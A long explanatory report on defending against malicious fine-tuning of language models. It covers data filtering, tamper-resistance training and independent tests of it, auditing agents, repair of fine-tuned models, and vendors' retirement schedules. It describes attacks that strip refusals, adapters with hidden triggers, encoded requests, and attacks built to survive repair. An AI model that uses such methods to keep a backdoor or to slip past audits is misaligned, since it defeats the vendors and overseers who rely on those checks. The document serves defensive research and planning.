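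A large developer tried something similar in October 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. This was a precaution before an open release, and not a response to a fine-tuning attack. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company took cyber-related data out of both the text it trained on and the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but kept general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

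| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by about a tenth, while the other improvements since K3 had raised it by far more. General programming skill probably carries over to finding and exploiting flaws, so a developer can't completely remove one and keep the other. The timing of the cuts may also matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts came after K3 had learned whatever was in its pretraining data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

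Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, it succeeded relative to its main open rival, DeepSeek, because the uncut model would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one does not. The scores don't show how much of the gap would remain if someone trained the open weights on the missing material.

### Training against simulated attacks

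The third method takes the attack itself as part of the training. The developer repeatedly attacks a copy of its own model and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known version, TAR (for "tampering attack resistance"). In slightly simplified notation, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

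$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A_k^{a}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the developer plans to release, and $A_k^{a}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attacker $a$ fine-tunes them for $k$ steps. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over different simulated attackers, so that the model learns to withstand more than one of them.

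The term $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves useful ability. It combines the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text with a penalty if its internal activations on that text drift from those of the model before this training began. Without this term, the developer could make the model tamper-resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers. The factors $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the relative importance of tamper resistance and useful ability.

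Training begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer copies the current weights, lets a simulated attacker fine-tune the copy, and measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the result. The developer then needs to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would lead to a better $L_{\text{TR}}$. Calculating this adjustment exactly would require tracing the effect of each change through all $k$ steps of the attack. TAR approximates it by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the original weights, so it can adjust the original in the same direction that improves the attacked copy. The developer combines this adjustment with one for the retain term, discards the copy, and starts the next round.

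The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training error as high as possible, it learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they got much better results by rewarding the attacked model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for its whole run. For refusals, they used a loss that favours refusing over answering.

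The team designed TAR to resist attackers who can run only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, such as 500. They tested it against up to 26 attackers, many of them unlike those used in training, and reported that the models resisted hundreds of steps and kept their general abilities.

Simulating longer attacks costs more. Suppose that each simulated attack takes 100 steps. A developer who runs a new one for every adjustment does about 101 training steps to make one step of progress. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), mainly from researchers at Tsinghua University, proposes a method called PATCHER that lowers this cost by running a long attack once and reusing the result. If $\delta$ is the total change that the simulated attack made to the weights, the defender minimises

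$$\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the model's error in giving safe answers and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The developer thus trains the model to answer safely both with the attack's changes added and without them. Reusing each 100-step attack for 50 adjustments would lower the cost to about three steps per adjustment. The stored $\delta$ goes slightly out of date as $\theta$ changes, but the researchers show that the resulting error is small when the learning rate is small. Their analysis also suggests why a defence may fail beyond its design budget: the more steps a real attack takes than the simulated one did, the less reliable the guidance that the simulation gave.

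### Independent tests

Other teams have found TAR much weaker than its inventors did. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because training it was delicate and took a lot of compute, and because two earlier groups had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated skills.

Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model published by TAR's developers, so the result can't be due to a faulty reconstruction. Its worst score under attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept losing more than half of a model's MMLU-Pro score for that much protection.

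They also built seven defences themselves, using the settings each defence's inventors recommended, and applied them to three models of about 8 billion weights. Four of the defences changed the average score under malicious attack by at most 0.04 on the two post-trained models. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, and the attacks still reached 0.70 or more. Their own build of TAR lowered the average score under attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

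The defences worked better against weaker attacks. The team repeated the test with attacks of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful, and tuned two defences for that threat. One of them, Booster, cut the score on a Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama 3 model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR cut the score on another Llama 3 model from 0.39 to 0.22. The effect on ability varied, with exam scores dropping by 0.07 and 0.08 in two of the cases the team describes. All of these models still reached at least 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

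These weaker attacks have little relevance to open weights, where nobody can limit an attacker to 64 steps. They may be more relevant to a closed vendor, which can limit the length of a job and screen out most openly harmful examples. A base model that tolerates the few that get through would then be useful. The test doesn't cover datasets in which no single example looks harmful, which were the ones that got past the screens in the previous section.

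The PATCHER paper compares its method with three older defences on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using attacks that could change every weight. The figures are the percentage of harmful requests in one standard test set that the model answered after each attack.

| Defence | First attack dataset | Second attack dataset | Third attack dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no special defence | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
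| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

TAR did worst throughout, and the older defences were mostly no better than having no defence. PATCHER did much better on the first two datasets and, according to its developers, kept the model useful, but it barely helped on the third. Developers of a new method have an interest in its rivals doing badly, and TAR itself looked strong until other teams tested it, so PATCHER needs testing by other teams before anybody relies on it.

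An attacker may not need to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one phase of the tuning process rarely works against attacks from another. Developers therefore can't assume that a base model that resists one known attack will resist others.

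### Time, cost and the models left behind

A vendor can deploy a new filter or data check within days of deciding on one. Retraining takes longer, even when the developer keeps most of the old model. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and K3.1 Pro just over three months later, on 23 October, and that was an ordinary upgrade by a company already set up to do it. The developer also has to repeat its safety and capability tests on any new model, and customers have to check that it still suits their products.

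If the classifier that filters pretraining data uses 0.83% of the compute that training takes, then retraining a model to benefit from a better filter takes about 120 times as much compute as running the classifier. Hardly any developer would do that because of one attack, but adding the filter to a model that the developer was going to train anyway takes little extra compute. Filtering is therefore a sensible precaution for the next generation of models but a very poor emergency measure. Training against simulated attacks can start from an existing model, so a developer could begin sooner, but the protection it provides has mostly failed independent tests.

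Retraining by any method produces new weights, so the old base model and the models customers have tuned from it stay as vulnerable as before. A closed-model vendor also has to stop accepting tuning jobs on the old base model, or attackers will keep choosing it.

A developer cannot withdraw or patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot had already put K3's weights on Hugging Face, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported, so releasing K3.1 Pro did not change the copies people had downloaded. K3 is worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro, so an attacker has little reason to prefer it for that purpose. But if a hardened successor had about the same abilities as the original, an attacker could keep using the original. Hardening an open model is therefore most useful when the new model can do something dangerous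 that no earlier open model could.

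## Re-testing, repairing and revoking customers' fine-tuned models

Tighter data checks and a more resistant base model help with future tuning jobs, but the vendor still has to decide what to do about the fine-tuned models customers already built on the old base. The vendor usually doesn't know which ones attackers made and which lost their safeguards by accident.

OpenAI keeps a record of each fine-tuning job, listing the starting model, training file, settings, random seed and customer's organisation. The name of a fine-tuned model also includes the name and date of its base model. OpenAI can therefore list every model that customers made from a weak base model and find the data behind each one, unless somebody has deleted the file.

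### Keeping the model behind a new filter

The least disruptive option is to leave the fine-tuned model running and filter its answers. This requires no training data and no judgement about individual customers. But the model still produces harmful answers as readily as before, so only the filter stops them from reaching users, and general-purpose filters can miss the failures of a particular fine-tuned model.

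*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a method that measures how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity and uses the results to generate a small classifier for that model. The classifier checks each prompt and sends harmful ones to a refusal, while the fine-tuned model answers the rest. In tests on held-out fine-tuned versions of two open models, harmful answers fell from between 19% and 31% to below 1%, and accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1% on average.

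Deliberate attacks often push the rate of harmful answers above 90%, so these tests seem to cover milder damage. A classifier that judges prompts might also miss requests encoded so that only the attacked model can decode them, as in the attack by Halawi and colleagues.

### Checking old files and models again

Rescanning a customer's stored training files is worthwhile if the screening tools have improved since the customer uploaded the files. OpenAI's tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, so a new scan would probably find some openly harmful files that the early checks let through. Rescanning wouldn't disturb any running model, but it would still miss datasets in which no single example looks harmful.

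The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built in October 2025 combines a scan with a re-test. It can read the training data, get a summary of the whole file, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to the attack it suspects. The team gave it different sets of these tools and measured how often it flagged attacked models.

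| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could only question the models found almost nothing, because it didn't know what to ask. A vendor that deletes training files to protect customers' privacy therefore loses much of its ability to find old attacks. With all the extra tools, though, the agent gave some harmless models high scores, so it caught very little at the strictest threshold.

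The eight attacked models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and all had got past OpenAI's own checks. The agent caught each attack in at least some of its audits. It did worst on one whose training data gave no visible hint of harm. The summary of the whole file helped the agent find another attack, in which only 1% of the examples were hostile.

A vendor can also examine a model's internal activity. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the refusal direction, which is roughly the difference between a model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The researchers compared this direction, layer by layer, in a trusted Llama model and in versions of it with adapters. One adapter trained on an ordinary task shifted the direction moderately, and five adapters with hidden triggers shifted it much further. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, which is an advantage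 over a fixed set of questions. But the comparison included only one clean adapter, so it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag honest customers' models.

### Why one re-test can mislead

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave 440 unsafe requests to two small open models and to fine-tuned versions of them. They repeated the test five times on the same model and got different scores each time, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. The scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for a racist request in one answer and complied with it in another.

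Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of the requests in some category. The vendor asks 20 questions and fails any model that gives two or more harmful answers. This model will pass about 74% of the time. If the vendor runs the test three times, the model has a 60% chance of failing at least once, although nothing about it has changed. A vendor that wants a fair result should average several runs. Judging a model by its worst run would catch more attackers, but also more honest customers.

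Repeated testing is practical. Fraser and colleagues published a log from OpenAI's service in which fine-tuning GPT-4o mini took 42 minutes and the safety evaluation that followed took about 13 minutes. At that pace, testing 10,000 models would take three months one at a time, or less than a day with 100 tests running at once.

### False alarms among 10,000 customers

If a vendor has 10,000 existing fine-tuned models and 10 of them are malicious, most of the customers that the agent flags would be honest, as with new tuning jobs. Mistakes also do more harm with existing models, because losing a model may stop a customer's product from working, while a failed tuning job only delays the customer.

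| Setting | Malicious models caught, of 10 | Honest customers flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, 5% false alarms | 6.0 | about 500 |
| All tools, 1% false alarms | 5.6 | about 100 |
| Further agent reviewing ten earlier audits, no false alarms in the test | 4.9 | 0 to about 300 |

Moving from the 1% to the 5% threshold would catch, on average, less than half an extra attacker and flag 400 more honest customers. There is a wide margin of error on the last row, which looks best. An agent that raises no false alarms in 100 audits could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. The real uncertainty is larger, since those audits covered only five harmless models.

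Auditing the flagged models again would be of limited help, since some mistakes would repeat. For example, the agent tended to give a high score to a harmless model trained on protein data because it mistook the data for false medical information, and it might well do so again. People would have to review the flagged cases.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody outside the vendors knows. If 100 of the 10,000 models were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 and also flag 99 honest customers' models. More than a third of the flagged models would then be malicious, instead of about one in twenty. Attacks could become that common if many people copied one after its publication. Even then, the agent is much better suited to choosing which models staff should examine first than to revoking models on its own.

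### Repeating the training on the new base

A vendor that still has the training file can rerun the customer's fine-tuning job on the new base model. This gives the customer a model fitted to the new weights, but the same data can do the same damage again. Most attempts to build a base model that resists such damage have failed, so the vendor should screen the file first and mix in safety examples.

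Mixing safety examples into a customer's data works very well when that data is benign. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on material from professional fields such as medicine and law. They used seven models that had no safety training, so only the adapter could teach a model to refuse. Harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time when the adapters were trained on the professional data alone, and 1.4% of the time when safety examples were mixed in. Mixing works much less well on openly harmful data, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

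The vendor also has to test every retrained model, because training is partly random. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which controls details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A pass for the old version is therefore weak evidence that the new one would pass, and the customer has to check again that the model does its job.

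Cost is the other obstacle. Repeating 10,000 jobs like those of Egler and colleagues would cost $1.2 million at customer prices, while a simple audit of all 10,000 models would cost about $10,000. OpenAI's customers will also be unable to repeat tuning jobs themselves once the company stops accepting them.

### Moving the fine-tune without new training

There is a much cheaper way to put a customer's changes on a new base. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtract the old base from the fine-tuned model and add the difference to the new base:

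$$\text{new} = \text{base}_2 + (\text{tuned} - \text{base}_1)$$

Every term is a full set of weights, and the calculation treats each weight separately. If the service stored the fine-tune as an adapter, the bracketed part is $BA$, so moving the fine-tune means loading the old adapter onto the new base. The matrices in the two bases must have the same shape. The method assumes that the same training would have changed both bases in roughly the same way.

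The changes from fine-tuning one version of a model often work when moved to a closely related version. When Lin and colleagues moved the changes from Meta's own tuning of Llama 3.0 onto the untuned Llama 3.1, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's tuned Llama 3.1. On school maths, its score rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below the 86.5% of Meta's version.

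A second experiment is closer to a customer's situation. The team tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish data and transferred the result to the tuned Llama 3.1, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The same procedure did not help with Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 was already better than the tuned Llama 3.0.

The method fails when the versions are too far apart. Lin and colleagues treated five stages in the training of one open model, OLMo 2, as separate versions. The last stage scored 65.5% on school maths. Adding the fine-tuning changes from the fourth stage raised its score to 77.1%, slightly more than fine-tuning the last stage directly, but adding those from the first stage cut it to 19.6%. A vendor that gives its old base model some extra safety training may therefore be able to move customers' adapters to the new version, but one that trains a new model from scratch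 on filtered data probably can't.

The formula gives the vendor no way to leave harmful changes behind. Suppose that the difference between the tuned model and the old base is $U + H$, where $U$ makes the model better at the customer's task and $H$ weakens its refusals. If the new base is the old one plus some extra safety training $S$, then

$$\text{new} = \text{base}_1 + S + U + H$$

The vendor knows only the sum of $U$ and $H$, so it moves both. $S$ may offset some of $H$, or $H$ may undo most of $S$.

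This is an inference from the formula, because the tests Lin and colleagues describe measure knowledge, maths, reasoning and instruction-following rather than refusals. But they also found that the effects of several kinds of alignment training carry over between versions, so weakened refusals probably do too. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes another way to transfer fine-tuning without retraining, recommends continuing to check the updated models for biases and errors. A vendor should test a moved fine-tune as it would a new model.

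### Repairing the model with safety examples

The vendor can instead keep the fine-tuned model and try to restore its refusals. *SLDR* (2026) groups the published repairs into four families. One restores the parts of the weights that matter for safety, and another rolls back, disturbs or prunes suspect weights. A third trains the model briefly on a few safety examples, and a fourth intervenes only while the model is answering.

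Brief training has produced the most striking results. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models with a single example, which paired a general question about bypassing security checks with a polite refusal. They chose it from 256 candidates using an algorithm that looks for the best example to restore the original refusals without affecting the customer's task. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after the harmful tuning and after the repair.

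| Tuning data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| Harmful examples with a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |
| Database task plus 100 harmful examples | 96.7 → 0.0 | 98.2 → 17.0 | 99.4 → 10.3 |

All three models ended up slightly safer than before the attack. In the last row, the Llama model's score on the database task fell only from 97.3 to 97.1. Using more safety examples added little safety and made the models worse at the task. The choice of example also mattered. On an older Llama model, 16.4% of harmful requests still succeeded when the example was a refusal about malware, compared with none for the best general refusals.

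The team also repaired a version of GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using ten examples because the service accepts no fewer. The repair reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 12.4% to zero. However, the model had been trained on harmless database examples, so this result concerns accidental damage rather than an attack.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, offer an explanation for why so little training can be enough. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. A layer-by-layer trace showed that the model still had a refusal signal, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it near the final layers. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate without changing any weights.

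This kind of repair takes minutes of computing and seems to leave honest customers' models almost unchanged, so a vendor could apply it to all 10,000 models without first working out which are malicious. The vendor would still need to test every repaired model, partly because the repair could make a model too quick to refuse without lowering its score on database queries.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, had less encouraging results. They used public datasets of safer and less safe answers to test six training methods for undoing deliberate attacks on two open models. The repairs worked only partly. The method that generally restored the most safety also reduced the model's usefulness the most, and some repairs made a model less safe. The single-example study used different training data and different tests, which may account for much of the disagreement.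 Until others repeat that study's result, a vendor should not expect every repair to work as well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also attacked and repaired one model five times in a row. Its usefulness declined modestly, and it tended to be somewhat less safe after each repair than after the previous one. On a closed service, an attacker who can still fine-tune the repaired model can undo the repair. Li and colleagues list an attack whose effects persist through later safety training. Zhang, He and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to their repair for future work.

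### Repairing the weights directly

Some repairs change the weights without requiring the person who applies them to do any safety training. They are meant mainly for people who download a finished adapter and have neither its training data nor safety examples. A host may be in the same position if customers bring adapters they trained elsewhere.

Older methods of this kind estimate one "safe" direction or region in the weights and push every adapter towards it. Arazzi and colleagues tested three of them. One reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 71% to 54%, and the other two reduced it from 54% to 47% and 44%. To find out why the effect was small, the team compared unsafe and safe versions of adapters from eight professional fields. The corrections for different fields pointed in nearly unrelated directions (their average cosine was 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and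 0 means unrelated), so a correction that makes a medical adapter safe does little for a legal one.

The paper's own method, NeWTral, is a separate neural network trained on pairs of unsafe and safe adapters. It computes a different correction for each new adapter, and it cut the success rate from 71% to 10% while keeping 87% of the specialist knowledge. Retraining with safety examples cut the rate to 2% and kept 88% of the knowledge, so a closed vendor that has the training file has little reason to prefer the weight repair, except to save computing.

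NeWTral did less well on 14 adapters that other people had published. The share of misuse requests that got a coherent harmful answer fell only from 49% to 35%, although 12 of the 14 adapters improved. NeWTral also failed against an attacker who had a copy of the repair network and built an adapter to resist it. After the repair, that adapter still answered 85% of harmful requests, while the same adapter without the added resistance answered 2.5%. A closed vendor could make such an attack harder by keeping its repair network private.

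*SafeGene* (2026) packages safety training as a reusable adapter. The developer trains it once, adds it to a customer's fine-tuned model, and adjusts its strength with a few safety examples. This could suit a service with thousands of adapters on one base model.

### Revoking a model or an account

Revoking a fine-tuned model is the most reliable way to stop its use. Once the vendor stops serving it, the customer keeps only the answers already received. Each job record names the model the job started from, so the vendor can use the records to find any later models that must also be revoked.

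OpenAI's published enforcement steps are poorly suited to customers' fine-tuned models. Its *Safety checks* guide describes a warning, a grace period of about seven days and loss of access, but these steps apply to GPT-5, which customers cannot fine-tune. The supervised fine-tuning guide lists only the GPT-4.1 family, and the *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, which covers training by trial and reward, lists only o4-mini. Seven days is also a long time to leave a model running if the vendor has good evidence that someone built it to cause harm.

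OpenAI can act faster. The same guide says that after suspicious activity that violates its safety policies, the company may "limit model access, or even block your account". The guide gives no procedure for withdrawing one fine-tuned model without affecting the rest of the account, and no example of OpenAI doing so. Whether the company may suspend a paying customer on suspicion would depend more on the customer's contract than on a technical guide.

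OpenAI monitors the use of models outside the GPT-5 family. While Fraser and colleagues were testing GPT-4o mini and their fine-tuned versions of it, they received an email saying that OpenAI had flagged their account for generating text for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly ten benchmark questions about promoting political beliefs. They couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and continued testing. The warning concerned the account rather than a particular fine-tuned model, and it went to researchers measuring safety.

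A blocked attacker may return under another name. OpenAI asks companies that build on its models to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it faces the same problem with its own customers. Revocation works best alongside a fix to the tuning service, because otherwise the attacker can upload the same file again.

Because many false alarms are likely, a vendor would do better to suspend a suspect model than to delete it. The vendor can stop loading the adapter within minutes and keep the file, so staff can study the attack and restore the model if the customer turns out to be honest. A vendor that doesn't want to judge customers individually can shut down the base model, which withdraws every fine-tuned version at once.

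## Retiring closed models: notice periods, exceptions and costs

If a vendor shuts down a base model along with its fine-tuned versions, every malicious fine-tune built on it stops working, including those the vendor never found. Re-testing and revocation, by contrast, depend on someone noticing the harm first. But a shutdown also takes away every honest customer's model, so vendors usually announce it months ahead, and malicious fine-tunes keep running in the meantime.

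### OpenAI's notice periods

OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down. An active model has no announced end date. The minimum notice depends on the kind of model.

| Kind of model | Minimum notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| Generally available models | 6 months |
| Specialised variants, such as coding models, and image generators | 3 months |
| Preview models | Much shorter, for example 2 weeks |

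These minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In such cases, an August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* policy promised as much notice as reasonably possible. OpenAI could therefore shut down a base model within days of discovering a serious attack and still comply with its policy. The policy does not define a safety concern, and its list of retirements, which goes back to 2022, does not mention a fine-tuning attack. The shortest notice on the list is three days, given without a stated reason for four Codex models (early models for writing code) in March 2023.

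OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models when it shuts down their base model, but it did not always do so. When it shut down a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024, it let customers keep the models they had tuned from it. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, an early 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, Ash_Alliants asked what would happen to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Another user listed past shutdowns and noted that the old GPT-3.5 fine-tunes still worked. OpenAI later set 23 October 2026 as the end date for all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that it had shut down older models on that date.

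If fine-tunes can keep running after their base model is retired, a vendor can presumably also withdraw every fine-tune in an emergency and keep the base model running. For most of the attacks described so far, this would be better than retiring the base model, because those attacks leave its safeguards intact. Customers who never fine-tuned the model would lose nothing. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention this option.

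### How OpenAI is closing its tuning service

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

These steps restrict new training but don't affect existing fine-tuned models. Since May, an attacker has not been able to open a new account and start fine-tuning. But someone who was already using a malicious fine-tuned model regularly would have counted as an active customer and could have kept training new ones.

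In August, OpenAI listed GPT-4o, o4-mini and the three sizes of GPT-4.1 as the models customers could fine-tune. Customers had also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and several older models.

| Base model | End date for fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, babbage-002, davinci-002 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 |

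That accounts for every base model on OpenAI's August list, so no self-serve fine-tune should keep running after 14 January. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), from the trade site Digital Matters, still gave that date on 4 December. A model trained on 6 January would run for about eight days. A possible exception is that OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, though it doesn't specify whether this covers fine-tuned models. An attacker would have to arrange this with OpenAI's sales team, so it is an unlikely way to keep a malicious model running unnoticed.

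On 14 October, OpenAI gave customers three months' notice of the January shutdown. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and gave no reason for the shorter notice. The policy's safety exception would permit it, but OpenAI has not said it used the exception. The cost of running old models could explain the short notice as well as an attack could, so the notice isn't evidence that an attack prompted the shutdown.

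In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI told developers why it was closing the tuning service. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI gave different reasons for the models it retired in October, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer guessed that the company was short of computing power. OpenAI did not mention attacks in either explanation, although closing the service will end attacks through it.

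### Azure's longer schedule

Customers can also tune some of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which has its own retirement timetable. Microsoft normally runs a generally available model for 18 months, and after the first 12 months only existing customers can use it. Microsoft gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but reserves the right to give less if the model has security or compliance problems.

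Microsoft retires fine-tuned models on Azure in two phases. It first stops new training, and later stops the models customers have already trained. The Azure dates for GPT-4.1 below come from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule.

| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Original model stops | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| Existing customers can no longer train new versions | 6 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 at the earliest |
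| Fine-tuned versions stop | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Azure thus planned to retire the original model three months before OpenAI but keep the fine-tuned versions running for nine months longer. When Microsoft introduced extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models in 2025, it said that some customers lacked the time to retrain and evaluate before the retirement date. In February 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned GPT-4o. By June Microsoft had moved it to 1 October 2027. Microsoft does not grant extensions on request. On Azure's separate service for government customers, it lists 14 October 2027 as the end date even for the original GPT-4.1.

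Suppose that in February 2027 researchers discover a new way to strip GPT-4.1's safeguards. OpenAI would have no self-serve fine-tunes of the model left to check. Under the June schedule, Azure would have about eight months of service left, and existing customers could still train new versions for at least the first two months. Microsoft would have to tighten its data checks, filter answers, re-test its customers' models or retire them early. OpenAI's shutdown would not protect Azure's customers, so researchers would need to report the attack to both companies.

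A customer who loses a fine-tuned model at OpenAI can't move it to Azure, because OpenAI never hands over the weights, but the customer still has the training data. The February post invited OpenAI's customers to bring their data to Azure and tune GPT-4o there with their existing code. An attacker could do the same if the data got past Microsoft's checks. For GPT-4.1, the schedule limited new tuning after 14 October 2026 to existing Azure customers, so an attacker would have needed to become one before then.

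Different retirement dates for the same model also confuse honest customers. Patel (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum whether GPT-4o mini would disappear from Azure too, and needed to switch "before my prod goes down". The reply was that one of the dates Patel had seen applied only to ChatGPT.

### Tuned Gemini and Claude models

Google does not list separate retirement dates for tuned Gemini models on Vertex AI. Under its March 2026 rules, Google Cloud blocks new access to a model, including new tuning, one month before the model's retirement date. After the retirement date, nobody can use the model. Google had typically set this date when it released a model, but by May it had changed its rules to announce the date only after releasing the next stable version. Customers may therefore have less time to plan.

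A tuned Gemini model appears to expire with its base model. In the Google forum post *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that a tuned model showed an expiry date of 5 February 2026, the date Google then planned to discontinue the base model. Google's March list gave 1 June as the base model's retirement date. The reply to Cristobal said only that the tuned model was still supported and that policies could change.

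Google's retirement dates also differ between services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer with a fine-tuned model reported that the cloud platform listed 20 October 2026, while the separate Gemini interface had announced no shutdown date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer wrote that Gemini 2.5 Flash was due to enter a scheme called Extended Lifecycle Access in October. The name suggests that some customers can keep a model for longer, but the post doesn't explain the terms.

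The Gemini interface lost tuning in May 2025, when Google retired its last tunable model there, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* directs customers to Vertex AI instead). About seven weeks earlier, Google had limited the interface's training settings in response to the attack that Labunets and colleagues reported. Those limits had narrowed the route of attack, and the retirement removed it. The timing looks like a coincidence, because Google retired the model exactly one year after releasing it. Google said it planned to bring tuning back to the interface.

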